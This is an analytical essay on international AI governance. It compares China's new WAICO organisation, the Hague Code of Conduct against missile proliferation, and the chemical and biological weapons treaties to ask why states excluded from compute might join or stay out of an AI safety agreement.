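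The Global Dialogue first met in July 2026, after a consultation that drew over 1,500 submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (skills, infrastructure and institutions) first. Most other groups ranked safety first.

This fits the participation test, in which S is small for most excluded states, while new skills or computing power (A) would help them immediately. A ministry that thinks this way will ask for capacity first. It may also worry about dangerous AI but assume that the United States and China will have to deal with it because they are building it.

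The ranking doesn't show that governments oppose safety, though, since a government that puts capacity-building first may put safety a close second. The ranking also combines governments that have compute with governments that don't. Most governments don't, so their preferences probably shaped the result, but a combined ranking can't show by how much. Governments also know that the UN has run training and development programmes for decades and has never inspected a data centre, so a government might ask the UN for capacity while expecting another body to handle safety.

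The ranking suggests that excluded states would first ask in a negotiation how an agreement would help their engineers. Drafters who propose limits on training and testing should expect this question from many delegations.

### What WAICO requires

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed WAICO in July 2025. No country formally announced that it would join until the signing ceremony a year later, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Its headquarters will be in Shanghai. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), a briefing for European readers on Chinese standards policy, describes WAICO as a counterpart to the Global Partnership on AI for developing countries. The Global Partnership works under the OECD.

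Magliveras reports that Article 2 of the founding agreement lists four purposes: making AI available to all, expanding cooperation in an open and non-discriminatory environment, narrowing the gap in access, and jointly addressing risks while promoting "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI". Article 3 restricts the organisation to civilian AI and gives it functions such as matching members that need AI services with members that can supply them, aligning technical standards, and encouraging open-source development.

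Safety is therefore one of the agreement's four purposes, and the agreement attaches no specific duties to it. Magliveras's account includes no obligation to test models, report training runs, limit what a company builds or admit inspectors. The Bletchley Declaration is more specific about the dangers but has no such obligations either, so China could sign both without changing what its developers do.

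The clearest duty in the WAICO agreement is to pay annual contributions. The Council, on which the member states sit, will set these using the classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency that coordinates international mail. The Union has ten classes and an extra one for the least developed countries, and the Council may also consider what each member can afford. Companies and individuals may contribute too, if the Council approves and the money does not distort the organisation's aims. A member can leave after at least a year's notice, but it still owes any contributions due.

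The voting rules matter to a state that complains of having no say elsewhere. Two-thirds of the members must be present for the Council to decide anything. They first try to reach consensus. If that fails, a decision needs two-thirds of the members present and voting. Suppose that all 37 states that had signed by August 2026 become members:

Quorum: 2/3 × 37 = 24.7, so 25 members

Votes needed if only 25 attend and all vote: 2/3 × 25 = 16.7, so 17

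Votes needed if all 37 attend and vote: 25

With full attendance, any 13 members can block a decision. Thirteen of the signatories are African, so together they could block anything China proposed. None of them has comparable influence over the chip rules, which the US government sets alone. But a formal vote doesn't guarantee influence. China hosts the organisation and has most of the technology that the other members want. A small state that depends on Chinese training and equipment will hesitate before voting against China.

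WAICO will begin work once three states have ratified the agreement. Magliveras worries that it could start with so few members that one or two governments make its decisions. With three members, two would make a quorum, and one of them could carry a decision alone if the other abstained. The organisation could also begin work long before most signatories have shown that they intend to take part.

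Chinese officials already call the first 29 signatories founding members. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) reports that deputy prime ministers from Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan attended, which suggests those three governments took the event seriously. The eight later signatures took less effort. According to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), Brunei and Togo sent ministers, but Iran, Sudan, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica signed through ambassadors already posted to China, and Vietnam signed through its acting head of mission. All eight signed within two days at the end of July.

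States can take more than a year to ratify an AI treaty after signing it. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a binding convention on AI, human rights and democracy for signature in September 2024. The convention concerns rights more than dangerous frontier models. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* shows that the EU signed on the first day and ratified 20 months later, in May 2026. Georgia, Iceland and Israel also signed on the first day but have not ratified, and neither have Canada and Japan, which signed in February 2025.

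### What China offers

President Xi Jinping made the offers in a speech to the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai the day after the signing. The most specific was 5,000 training places over five years. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that these are for developing countries. In the Mail & Guardian, the columnist Imran Khalid lists two more offers. China will set up centres for applying AI with regional groups such as the African Union, the Arab League and ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc. It will also help 30 more countries use Mazu, a Chinese early-warning system for dangerous weather already used by more than 40 national weather agencies.

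These offers are modest. If the 36 signatories other than China shared all 5,000 places equally, each would get about 28 a year. If 130 developing countries shared them, each would get fewer than eight. Those places could help a small ministry with no AI specialists, but they would not move a country up the compute hierarchy. None of the three offers includes advanced chips, which China itself is short of.

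China did not reserve these benefits for members either. The training places are for developing countries in general, and the regional centres would serve blocs that include many non-signatories. A benefit that outsiders also receive adds nothing to A in the participation test. The same is true of Chinese AI models. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of comments published by a Central European institute, the economist Alicia García Herrero writes that Chinese laboratories publish the weights of many of their models (the numbers that a model learns in training), so anyone can download, run and adapt them. The Nigerian government, for example, can use these models without signing.

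Only members would get a vote in the Council, the matching service for buyers and suppliers of AI, and any projects the Council later approves. For most of them the main attraction is probably the status of helping to found an organisation that makes rules, after years of attending other people's meetings as guests or being absent. Khalid, a supporter, contrasts WAICO in his article with arrangements that ration compute through "technological tiering" and tests of trustworthiness. This is a fair description of the American chip rules, but he does not mention that WAICO offers no compute either.

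Membership requires little of states, which makes it more interesting that most have stayed out. Delegations from 102 countries and international organisations attended the conference, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026), so most of those attending did not sign. Thailand's prime minister attended without signing, according to Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *Beijing Offers Countries of the Global South an Alternative* (2026). The Ukrainian service is hostile to Russia and its partners, but it had little reason to fabricate the prime minister's attendance.

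India is the largest absentee from WAICO. Ludovika, a Hungarian university publication, suggests that India stayed out partly because Pakistan, which relies heavily on Chinese weapons, is a member. India also has a large AI industry and had hosted its own summit five months earlier, so it had less need of a Chinese platform to be heard. Seven of the ten BRICS countries have signed, and Egypt and the United Arab Emirates are the other two that have not. The UAE obtained its own favourable chip rule from the United States in the same month as the WAICO ceremony and may have seen little to gain from a gesture towards China, though no public statement confirms this.

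SESEC reports a Chinese estimate that the 37 signatories contain nearly half of the world's population. Adding up national populations gives closer to 40%, and less than a quarter without China. WAICO is a sizeable group, but it can't claim to speak for the excluded states as a whole.

### Exit or hedging?

A state exits when it leaves one set of institutions for another, and it hedges when it belongs to both so that it can favor either one later. The difference matters to anyone drafting a safety agreement because only the hedging state can still be persuaded.

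Several WAICO signatories have kept their places elsewhere:

- Brazil endorsed the Bletchley and Paris texts and belongs to the Global Partnership on AI.
- Indonesia signed at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris, and has applied to join the OECD.
- Kenya signed the same three texts and was a founding member of the network of AI safety institutes.
- Serbia signed at Paris, and in 2024 it hosted a summit of the Global Partnership on AI.
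- Georgia signed the Council of Europe convention, and its signature still stands.

These five states are better described as hedging. They gave up nothing to join WAICO, and the agreement does not require members to leave other bodies. Joining also didn't visibly damage their access to American chips. The November 2026 export rule listed three signatories, Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia, as suspect countries. But it also listed Singapore and Thailand, which had not signed, and left out Kenya and South Africa, which had. The US Bureau of Industry and Security seems to have focused on where chips were being diverted and paid little attention to which states had signed.

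Of the 37 signatories, only Brazil, China, Indonesia and Kenya were at Bletchley. Many of the others, such as Cuba, Iran and Myanmar, had no place in the Western-led bodies, so joining WAICO is neither an exit nor a hedge for them. It may be the first AI organisation outside the UN to offer them membership.

Specialists disagree about where this leads. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a free-expression organisation, tells CEIAS that WAICO is one of several parallel institutions through which China wants to normalise state control of information. He thinks WAICO could succeed without replacing existing bodies, because members could pick up Chinese approaches there and promote them in more influential forums. A state that belongs to both would therefore be more useful to China than one that had left those forums. He is particularly worried about Serbia because it is a European state endorsing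 the project early.

Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at CEIAS, suggests that WAICO may be better understood as a framework for AI projects China was already running with individual countries than as mainly a rule-making body. She expects Chinese standards to spread more through infrastructure and models than through documents. She adds that frequent changes in American policy make China look like the steadier partner. If she is right, the agreements a country signs are a poor guide to its direction. A government could attend every Western summit and never announce an exit while its ministries came to depend on Chinese systems.

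Blablová also points out that WAICO treats AI safety largely as a matter of distributing capabilities to states that lack them. Governments had ranked their priorities similarly in the UN consultation a few months earlier. But she sees a possible gain for safety in the narrower sense. In studies, some leading Chinese models were easier to trick into giving harmful answers than comparable Western ones. Many WAICO members are likely to use those models, so they would benefit if the organisation pressed Chinese developers to test them more thoroughly. The Council's voting rules would allow members to ask for that, and whether they do will be better evidence of their interest in safety than the agreement they signed.

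Ratifications will also help separate the two readings. A government that is hedging can sign quickly and then delay ratification, which maintains good relations with China without further commitment. If Brazil and Indonesia ratify, pay their contributions and send senior officials to Shanghai but junior ones to the summits, the evidence for the exit reading becomes stronger.

### A dialogue for two

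In September 2026 the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI that includes no other states. These two governments could do the most to limit dangerous training runs.

If the two powers agree in the dialogue to restrain their developers, an excluded state becomes safer without having to join anything. That could weaken the case for signing a wider agreement later, because the worst danger would seem to be under control.

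The dialogue could also produce a text that the two powers present to other states as finished. A government that has asked for years to take part in drafting would have good reason to object, even if it agreed with every line. The WAICO signatories joined an organisation whose stated principle is extensive consultation, but China, its host, is now discussing the most important questions privately with Washington. Blablová expects WAICO to give China a standing group of supporters for its positions at the UN. That support could also strengthen China in talks with the United States, but the WAICO agreement, as Magliveras describes it, does not oblige China to consult the other members before it makes a deal.

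## Missile export controls and the Hague Code of Conduct

In 2002, the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) had 33 members, all suppliers of missile technology, who coordinated which rocket technology they would not export. That year, members offered the rest of the world an almost finished agreement, the Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation. This is the closest arms-control parallel to an AI safety agreement that the states with compute write first and then offer to everyone else.

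### A club of rocket makers

Canada, France, West Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States founded the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987. It is an informal understanding rather than a treaty and now has 35 members, according to the MTCR's website. Its strictest controls cover rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km, along with their engines, stages and guidance sets. Members should almost always refuse to export these, whatever the buyer wants them for, and may never export the factories that make them. Members have more discretion over a longer list of parts and materials, many of which have other uses. A member must also consult its partners before selling anything that one of them has refused to sell.

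Satellite launchers come under the same limits as missiles. According to the MTCR's guidelines, these limits are not meant to hold back civilian space programmes, but the regime describes the technology in a launcher as "virtually identical" to that in a ballistic missile. A government that wants to launch weather satellites may therefore be unable to buy a guidance system.

States with young space programmes called this discriminatory. Smith (2002) points out in *Rules for the Road?* that the regime's members and the states that followed its rules already held all the world's missiles of intermediate range and above. They could therefore object to certain other states having such missiles, but not to the missiles themselves. India told a UN committee in 2002 that refusals to sell dual-use technology had done "immense damage" to peaceful development in poorer countries. Developing countries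 make the same complaint about chemical export controls.

### How the members wrote the code

By the late 1990s, several states outside the Missile Technology Control Regime could make missiles, and some, such as North Korea, were selling them. Export controls could not stop suppliers that had never agreed to them, so in 1999 the regime's members began to discuss a standard of behaviour for all states.

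According to Ahlström's *Non-proliferation of ballistic missiles*, the regime's members worried that other governments would judge the draft code by who wrote it, because the regime had a poor reputation among non-members. They wrote it themselves anyway, since they wanted a quick result and no other international forum had the technical expertise. They agreed on a first version in October 2000 and then asked outsiders for comments.

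In September 2001 the members approved a final draft. The MTCR's *Press Release 28 September 2001* (2001) promised a negotiation open to all states "on the basis of equality". But the members had also decided that any amendment would need consensus and that the code would have a fixed launch date. Consensus rules usually let one unhappy government block a text, but this one let a single satisfied government block any change to it. If the talks produced no agreement, the original draft would stand. Ahlström calls this "reverse consensus".

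The European Union then organised meetings in Paris and Madrid, but neither included formal negotiations. According to *Stuck on the Launch Pad?* (Smith, 2002), the United States said it would reject any substantial change. *Code of Conduct Aims to Stop Ballistic Missile Proliferation* (Kerr) describes a few concessions. The drafters added a reference to the UN Charter for governments that wanted the UN to handle the matter, and removed a phrase about similarities between launchers and missiles.

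The offer to states with space programmes shrank with each draft. Under the October 2000 version, which appeared in Disarmament Diplomacy's *Preventing Missile Proliferation* (2001), subscribers would consider "incentives" for states that gave up missile or launcher programmes. The 2001 draft contained only "cooperative measures", which willing states would arrange between themselves. When delegates in Paris complained that this was too weak, France deleted the whole section. Only a sentence in the preamble remains, under which subscribers "may wish to consider" cooperating.

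Smith mentions a more concrete proposal, under which MTCR members would launch satellites at a discount for states that agreed to build neither missiles nor launchers. Those states could have used satellites without having the technology to launch them, much as an excluded state might get access to an AI model without the chips to train one.

### What subscribers do, and what they get

The code took effect on 25 November 2002 with 93 subscribers. Each promises to show restraint in developing and testing ballistic missiles that could carry weapons of mass destruction, and to abide by three older space treaties. Once a year, each subscriber must describe its missile and launcher policies and report the number and class of rockets it launched. Before each launch, it must notify the other subscribers of the rocket's type, planned launch time, launch area and direction. Inviting foreign observers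 to a launch site is voluntary. The code isn't legally binding, and breaking it carries no formal penalty.

The Fondation pour la Recherche Stratégique's *Welcome Package for Outreach Events* (2024), an EU-funded guide for prospective subscribers, describes joining the Hague Code of Conduct as "extremely easy, cost-free". The guide is promotional, but critics of the code agree that it requires little. A state without missiles fills in a standard form once a year.

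In return, subscribers can read each other's declarations and launch notices and present themselves as responsible, but they get no technology or money. The EU has nevertheless funded recruitment and support for the code since 2008, and in December 2025 it committed over €1 million more, according to the European Union's *EU Statement at the 25th Annual Regular Meeting* (2026).

The code had 145 subscribers in August 2026, about three-quarters of the world's states, according to the Finnish Foreign Ministry's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026), issued by 41 governments. Growth has nearly stopped, and the last new subscriber was Qatar in March 2024, according to the HCoC Project Team's *Jordan takes the Chairmanship of the Code* (2026).

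### Who stayed out

The table lists the main holdouts and their reasons. The reasons come mostly from statements made around the 2002 launch. Those for the Latin American states also come from *The HCoC and Latin America* (Maitre and Héau, 2021).

| State | Reason given |
|---|---|
| China | Wanted the transparency measures to be voluntary |
| Israel | Disclosure would harm its security and did not suit the Middle East |
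| Pakistan | Discriminatory drafting, no attention to its security concerns, and no coverage of cruise missiles |
| Iran | Wanted the UN to deal with missiles |
| Egypt | The talks fell short of a genuine multilateral negotiation |
| Brazil | The code could hinder civilian space programmes |
| Mexico, Bolivia, Cuba | Members wrote it outside the UN, and it does too little for disarmament |
| North Korea, Syria | Declined to attend the Paris and Madrid meetings |

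China and Israel objected to the code's duties, since both had missile programmes that they did not want to describe. Egypt and Mexico complained more about who had written the code, where they had written it, and what they had left out. Pakistan raised both kinds of objection.

Some states support the code without subscribing to it. In December 2020, 176 states voted for a UN resolution supporting the code, which then had 143 subscribers, so at least 33 of those votes came from non-subscribers. Brazil has voted for such resolutions eight times out of ten. Mexico abstained on the first four and has supported every one since. Perhaps these governments find it easier to accept the code when the UN puts it to a vote, or voting for it may be even less of a burden than subscribing.

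### Brazil joins the club

Brazil began building research rockets in the 1960s with American help, and in 1979 it set out to build a satellite launcher, the VLS, with the military in a central role. *Brazil's Accession to the MTCR* (Bowen, 1996) describes how two Brazilian companies began developing ballistic missiles from the research rockets in the mid-1980s. Brazilian engineers also reportedly helped Iraq extend the range of its Scud missiles. The suspicion that a civilian launcher could become a weapon was therefore well founded.

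The United States persuaded its partners to stop selling Brazil launcher technology, including French rocket engines. By 1992, American policy ruled out exports for any Brazilian missile or launcher, as the Brazilian Embassy in Washington (1992) reported in a cable.

Brazil then changed its programme and its laws. In 1994 it put a new civilian agency in charge of space and promised to follow the MTCR's export guidelines. In August 1995, President Fernando Henrique Cardoso declared that Brazil no longer had or intended to make long-range missiles for weapons of mass destruction. He signed an export-control law on 10 October 1995, according to a US embassy cable published by Scoop, and the MTCR's members admitted Brazil the next day. They required Brazil to end a series of missile projects but let it keep the launcher. To encourage Brazil to join, the Clinton administration had waived sanctions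 over a transfer of Russian missile technology to the country.

Malaysia's permits for American chips, by contrast, did not keep it off the 2026 list of suspect countries. Brazil knew what reward it was working towards, but nobody had offered Malaysia a seat in any group that sets the rules.

It is hard to say how much the embargo contributed to Brazil's change of policy. Bowen writes that the embargo had almost halted work on the launcher, but he also credits Brazil's return to civilian government, the end of its rivalry with Argentina, and its hope for a permanent seat on the UN Security Council. The Brazilian Foreign Ministry (1990) blamed the launcher's delays mainly on shortages of money and staff, and partly on the MTCR's restrictions. Governments that already had reasons to abandon their missiles gave up less by joining than those that still wanted them.

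### India builds its own engine

India's launcher programme also worried the United States. Its Agni missile, first tested in 1989, used a rocket motor from an Indian satellite launcher. But the technology India was trying to buy in the early 1990s was less suited to weapons. It had ordered engines from Russia, along with the know-how to make them. The engines burn liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen, which have to stay extremely cold, so a missile using them could not easily stand ready for launch.

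In 1992 the United States imposed sanctions on the Indian space agency and its Russian supplier. Russia agreed in 1993 to deliver finished engines but not the know-how to build them. India spent about twenty years developing its own engine, which first worked in flight in January 2014.

In 2002, India refused to subscribe to the code because, in its view, the text did not properly distinguish space launchers from missiles. Smith thought this objection "a little spurious", since the code explicitly endorses the peaceful use of space. He believed India was really objecting because the code did not promise better access to technology. India and Pakistan already notified each other of missile launches, so both were familiar with one of the code's main duties. Smith concludes that the code's origins and a wider sense of discrimination had kept both countries from subscribing.

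India subscribed to the code in June 2016 and joined the MTCR later that month. The code still covered launchers and missiles together, so a change in its wording can't explain why India subscribed. But India's circumstances had changed. It no longer needed the Russian know-how, its relations with the United States were much better, and it could now expect to become one of the states that set the export rules.

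The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *MTCR Fact Sheet* (2020) suggests that India may also have joined the regime to make its existing long-range missiles look more legitimate. India wanted to join the group that coordinates nuclear exports, and membership in the missile regime could help its case. All of these motives concern standing at least as much as technology.

### What admission bought

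Brazil had hoped to import what its launcher lacked, especially guidance technology. Bowen considered this one of the two main benefits of joining, along with a better chance of renting out Brazil's launch site near the equator. In March 1996, Brazil and the United States signed an agreement on civilian space cooperation.

Membership did not guarantee sales, however. The MTCR's members have stated that joining gives a state "no entitlement to obtain technology" from the others. According to the Brazilian Embassy in Washington (1996), a representative of the American aerospace company Lockheed said five months after Brazil's admission that the company needed the US government's consent, as well as Brazil's adherence to the regime, to operate there. Argentina gave up its missile programme and joined in 1993, but according to Smith, export controls were still blocking its access to launcher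 technology in 2002.

The VLS failed on both of its test flights, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Brazil's Rockets and Missiles Update 2000* (2000). Brazil later turned to a smaller launcher that it is developing with Germany. That cooperation might have been impossible under the old embargo, but it came too late to save the VLS.

India gained more from membership within a year of joining the regime. Before then, India and Russia had kept the range of their jointly built cruise missile below 300 km. In March 2017 they tested a version that could fly much further.

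Both countries also gained a veto, because the regime makes decisions, including on membership, by consensus. India can now block Pakistan's admission or a rule it considers discriminatory. A state that complains of having no say may value this veto more than a few export licences. But while a supplier club can grant licences to every excluded state, it can't give them all a veto and still expect to reach agreement.

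In the participation test, admission to a supplier club certainly raises a government's standing (R) and may raise its access (A). Suppliers judge each sale separately, so they can stop selling to a member that breaks its promises. This gives the member a continuing reason to comply, but it also makes the offer of membership less attractive, because a government can't tell how much technology it will receive.

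Membership did not secure Brazil's support for the regime's later projects either. When the code opened in 2002, Brazil was the only one of the regime's 33 members that refused to subscribe, and it still has not joined. It had accepted the export rules that came with membership, but it thought the code could hinder its space programme.

### Legitimacy or light duties?

The code's 145 subscribers could suggest that most governments think it legitimate, or only that most find its reporting requirements easy to meet. The response of states with missile or space-launch programmes to disclose is better evidence of whether governments think the code legitimate.

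Ahlström names six states outside the MTCR that were pursuing long-range missiles in the late 1990s: India, Iran, Iraq, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan. None of them subscribed to the code at its launch, though Iraq was not invited. By 2026 only India and Iraq had subscribed, a third of the group compared with three-quarters of all states. Iraq subscribed under a later government, and India subscribed as it was joining the MTCR. Many of the subscribers that have large missiles, such as the United States, Russia and France, helped write the code.

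Light duties probably explain most of the subscriptions, but they can't explain why Mexico still has not subscribed. Mexico has no ballistic missiles to declare and supports the code at the UN, which suggests that the code's origin and scope can keep a state out even when membership would require almost nothing of it. India and Pakistan's refusal to subscribe in 2002 supports the same conclusion, since they were already exchanging launch notices. A safety agreement with light duties might attract most excluded states however it was drafted, but some of those with data centres or AI ambitions might still stay out because of who drafted it.

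John Bolton, who led the American delegation in 2002, said the United States was "not concerned" about the states that stayed away from the code and preferred to know who was prepared to live by its terms. An information-sharing code can work without some states, because its members still benefit from the notices they exchange. A limit on dangerous AI training would be harder to maintain if states stayed out, because the training could move to those states.

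### Rockets and training runs

There were few rocket makers in 1987, as there are few frontier AI developers now, so seven governments were enough to start a group that restricted missile exports. The group delayed some missile programmes by years, but it could not prevent new suppliers from appearing outside it. The chip supply is even more concentrated, so restricting chip exports may work for longer, except against states that can rent compute.

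Rocket launches are also much easier to observe than training runs. Satellites can detect the heat of a large launch and radar can follow the rocket, so other states can often tell that a launch was not announced in advance without visiting the site. In August 2026, for example, the 41 governments complained that recent missile tests in the Pacific had not followed the usual notification practices.

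Under an AI agreement modelled on the code, states might declare their AI policy each year and give notice before each large training run. Such an agreement would be easy to sign but hard to check, because a data centre's size and electricity use don't show whether it is training a new frontier model or running an old one for customers. A state that left a training run out of its declaration would be much less likely to be caught than one that launched a missile without notice.

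## Chemical and biological weapons treaties and the export-control dispute

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 and the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. Both are binding, and each bans a whole class of weapon for every member. Under both treaties, developing states have complained that they gave up the weapons but richer members still restrict their access to chemicals, microbes and equipment with peaceful uses. The chemical treaty has had inspectors from the start, but the biological treaty still has none, and negotiations to add them collapsed in 2001. Since the chemical treaty got inspectors despite this complaint, complaints about unequal access don't seem to be enough to stop states from accepting inspections.

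### The Australia Group

Most of the complaints concern the Australia Group, a supplier club like the one for missiles. Iraq used nerve agents and mustard gas in its war with Iran in the 1980s, and several governments responded by requiring licences to export certain chemicals. Their rules differed, and buyers often got around them. In June 1985, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Australia brought 15 countries and the European Commission together in Brussels to make the rules more uniform. The group later added biological items, and its members are now 42 states and the European Union, according to NTI's *Australia Group (AG)*.

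Australia Group members require licences to export 89 chemical ingredients of weapons, as well as listed pathogens and some manufacturing equipment. A fermenter, for instance, can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon. The group's *Activities* states that members refuse an export only if they have "a well founded concern" that it could end up in a weapons programme. Each government decides this for itself, and a buyer who is refused has no independent body to appeal to.

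All the group's members belong to both treaties, but so do about 150 states outside the group. Members can block the sale of a fermenter to a vaccine institute in one of those states, even if that state has fully complied with both treaties.

### Promises of peaceful trade

Article X of the biological treaty commits members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes. Article XI of the chemical treaty bars members from restricting peaceful chemical trade with each other in ways that are incompatible with their treaty obligations, and requires them to review their national trade rules.

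Exporting states defend their controls by citing other articles of the same treaties. Article III of the biological treaty forbids members to help anyone acquire biological weapons, and Article I of the chemical treaty contains a similar ban. The Australia Group's *Objectives of the Group* presents export licences as a way to meet these duties. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Australia Group at a Glance*, critics reply that the group conflicts with the promise of exchange. Both positions have some merit because neither treaty specifies who decides whether a particular refusal is justified.

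In August 1992, as the chemical weapons talks were ending, Australia announced on the exporters' behalf that they would review their controls, with the aim of removing them for states that fully complied with the treaty. This partial concession helped make the final text acceptable, but removing the controls was only an aim, and they are still in place. Iran and other critics regard this as a broken promise.

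### How the chemical treaty gained its members

| | Chemical treaty | Biological treaty |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | April 1997 | March 1975 |
| Members | 193 | About 190 |
| Who may keep the weapons | Nobody | Nobody |
| Inspections | Routine visits to declared sites, and challenge inspections at a member's request | None |
| Permanent body | An inspectorate with several hundred staff | A support unit with a handful of staff |
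| Trade limits on non-members | Since 1997, tightened in 2000 | None |

The two treaties now have almost the same number of members, so a treaty can attract nearly every state without inspectors or trade limits. But the chemical treaty grew much faster. The biological treaty had 143 members in 2001, according to Nicholas Sims's article in the Harvard Sussex Program's *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* (2001). The chemical treaty had about as many that year, only four years after it took effect. It grew faster partly because the Cold War was over and governments were more willing to sign arms-control agreements.

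The chemical treaty's terms probably helped too. The ban applied equally to the strongest members, including the United States and Russia, which had the largest stockpiles to destroy. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections, gives every member a vote in its main conference. Members can get help if someone attacks or threatens them with chemical weapons. This mattered to Iran, which had recently suffered such attacks and joined in 1997 despite its objections to the Australia Group.

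The trade limits gave states another reason to join. They came in stages, according to how dangerous a chemical is and how widely industry uses it:

- Since April 1997, members may not send non-members the chemicals on the strictest list, which includes nerve agents and has almost no commercial uses.
- Since April 2000, they may not trade with non-members in a second group of chemicals. One of these is thiodiglycol, which goes into inks and dyes but can also be made into mustard gas.
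- For a third group, which industry uses in large quantities, they may sell to non-members but must first get a certificate from the buyer's government about the intended use.

In the participation test, these limits reduce the value of staying outside (O). In 1997, while the Senate was deciding whether to ratify the treaty, the American chemical industry warned that it could lose hundreds of millions of dollars in exports if the United States stayed out.

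It is hard to measure how many states joined because of the limits. Well over 100 had joined before the ban on the second group began, though some may have done so in anticipation. Israel and Egypt have stayed out despite the limits. Israel signed the treaty but has never ratified it, and Egypt refuses to join while Israel remains outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Both governments' reasons have more to do with regional security than with access to chemicals.

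Trade limits on non-members encourage states to join the treaty, since joining frees them from the limits. Joining doesn't exempt a state from the Australia Group's controls, so those controls make membership worth less to any state that expects to be denied exports.

Syria shows the weakness of recruiting states by threat. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, when the United States was threatening air strikes over a sarin attack near Damascus. Other states helped destroy the stockpile it declared, but international investigators later found that its forces had kept using chemical weapons. The participation test predicts this behaviour from a state that joins only to avoid a penalty and thinks it can hide a breach.

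### What developing states asked for in the biological talks

In 1994, members of the biological treaty set up a negotiating group to write a protocol, a binding addition to the treaty. Ward (2004), who was deputy head of the US delegation until early 2001, describes the talks in *The BWC Protocol*. Western states wanted declarations of biological facilities, visits by inspectors, and investigations of suspected breaches. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of developing countries, insisted that the talks also cover Article X.

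Its members also demanded aid. They wanted binding commitments to help pay for laboratories and vaccine factories, a committee to oversee cooperation, and expert visits to facilities that needed technical advice. In 1999 they proposed that the organisation cut back its random inspections if too many facilities asked for advice, which might have meant no random inspections at all in a busy year.

The demands on exports went further. Ward names Iran, India, Pakistan and China as the main authors of a plan with three parts:

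1. A government would have to approve an export if the buyer's state gave assurances that the use was peaceful.
2. If it refused and consultations failed, a panel of independent experts would decide by majority vote, and its decision would be binding.
3. Members would have to dissolve existing export clubs, including the Australia Group.

An independent panel would have given buyers a way to appeal refusals, which they lacked. Ward objects that an exporter would often have had to reveal secret intelligence to win. If a government refused to export a fermenter because an informant had described a hidden weapons laboratory, it would have had to expose the informant or lose the case. This is a serious difficulty, but it doesn't mean exporters must answer to nobody. Ward doesn't discuss weaker panels, such as one that could criticise a refusal without overturning it.

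### Why the United States rejected the text

In March 2001 the chairman of the talks, Tibor Tóth, issued a 218-page compromise text. It kept declarations, visits and investigations, and largely left out the plan to replace national export controls. On 25 July the US negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the text and said no amendment could make it acceptable. The State Department's International Information Programs office published his statement in *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would "Not Achieve its Objectives"* (2001).

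Mahley mainly argued that inspections designed for chemistry would not work for biology. Companies make the ingredients of chemical weapons in a limited number of recognisable plants, while almost any sizeable biological facility could be used for weapons work. He said the United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of relevant facilities.

A rough calculation shows the problem. Suppose that inspectors made 100 random visits a year in a country with 10,000 relevant facilities:

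Chance that a given facility gets a visit in one year: 100 ÷ 10,000 = 1%

Chance of at least one visit in ten years: 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10%

In the participation test, honesty was the better choice for the coerced state only if its chance of being caught cheating was at least 75%. Inspectors might find nothing even if they visited the right building.

Supporters of the protocol saw random visits as one check among several. The Harvard Sussex Program's editorial argued that declarations, visits and investigations would reinforce each other, because a government planning to cheat could not be sure of hiding all the signs. Brazil told the negotiators that no treaty could be "absolutely fool-proof".

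Mahley also thought inspections would endanger American commercial secrets and research on defences against biological weapons. In September 2001, the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had secretly built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb for defensive research. American officials would not have wanted to explain the project to foreign inspectors, whatever its purpose.

He gave export controls their own section, complained that some states wanted to abolish them, and called the convention "a disarmament treaty, not a trade treaty". But he also objected to inspections, and would have done so even if every developing state had dropped its trade demands.

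Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that Secretary of State Colin Powell claimed the previous administration would probably have reached the same conclusion. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated that administration's policy on biological weapons, replied that it would have "embraced" the protocol.

### Who else objected to inspections

Several other states also wanted weaker inspections. According to Ward, Russia, with China's support, wanted no investigations of suspicious disease outbreaks. Russia had a particular reason to oppose such investigations, because an accident at a secret Soviet weapons facility had caused an anthrax outbreak in 1979. Russia also proposed that a facility count as innocent if it held less than set quantities of pathogens. Pakistan wanted the right to refuse an investigation on national security grounds.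 Iran, India, Pakistan and China wanted compulsory consultations before any investigation, which would have given a guilty state time to remove evidence.

Unequal access to technology doesn't easily explain these objections. Russia had inherited an enormous weapons programme, and the other four had military secrets to protect. The United States suspected Russia, China and Iran of breaking the treaty, but it was refusing inspections itself, and its suspicions aren't proof.

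Developing states as a whole were less hostile to inspections than Ward's account might suggest. South Africa submitted 78 of the group's roughly 450 working papers, while the United States submitted 16 (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001, *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*). Brazil spoke for 35 countries from several regions that wanted to finish the protocol on the basis of Tóth's text.

### Did unequal access cause the deadlock?

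The best evidence that the export-control dispute undermined support for the Biological Weapons Convention protocol comes from April and May 2001. Iran indicated that there would be no protocol without a solution on transfers. Nine states, including China, India, Indonesia and Mexico, jointly demanded binding and non-discriminatory export rules. The talks worked by consensus, so any one of these states could have blocked the result.

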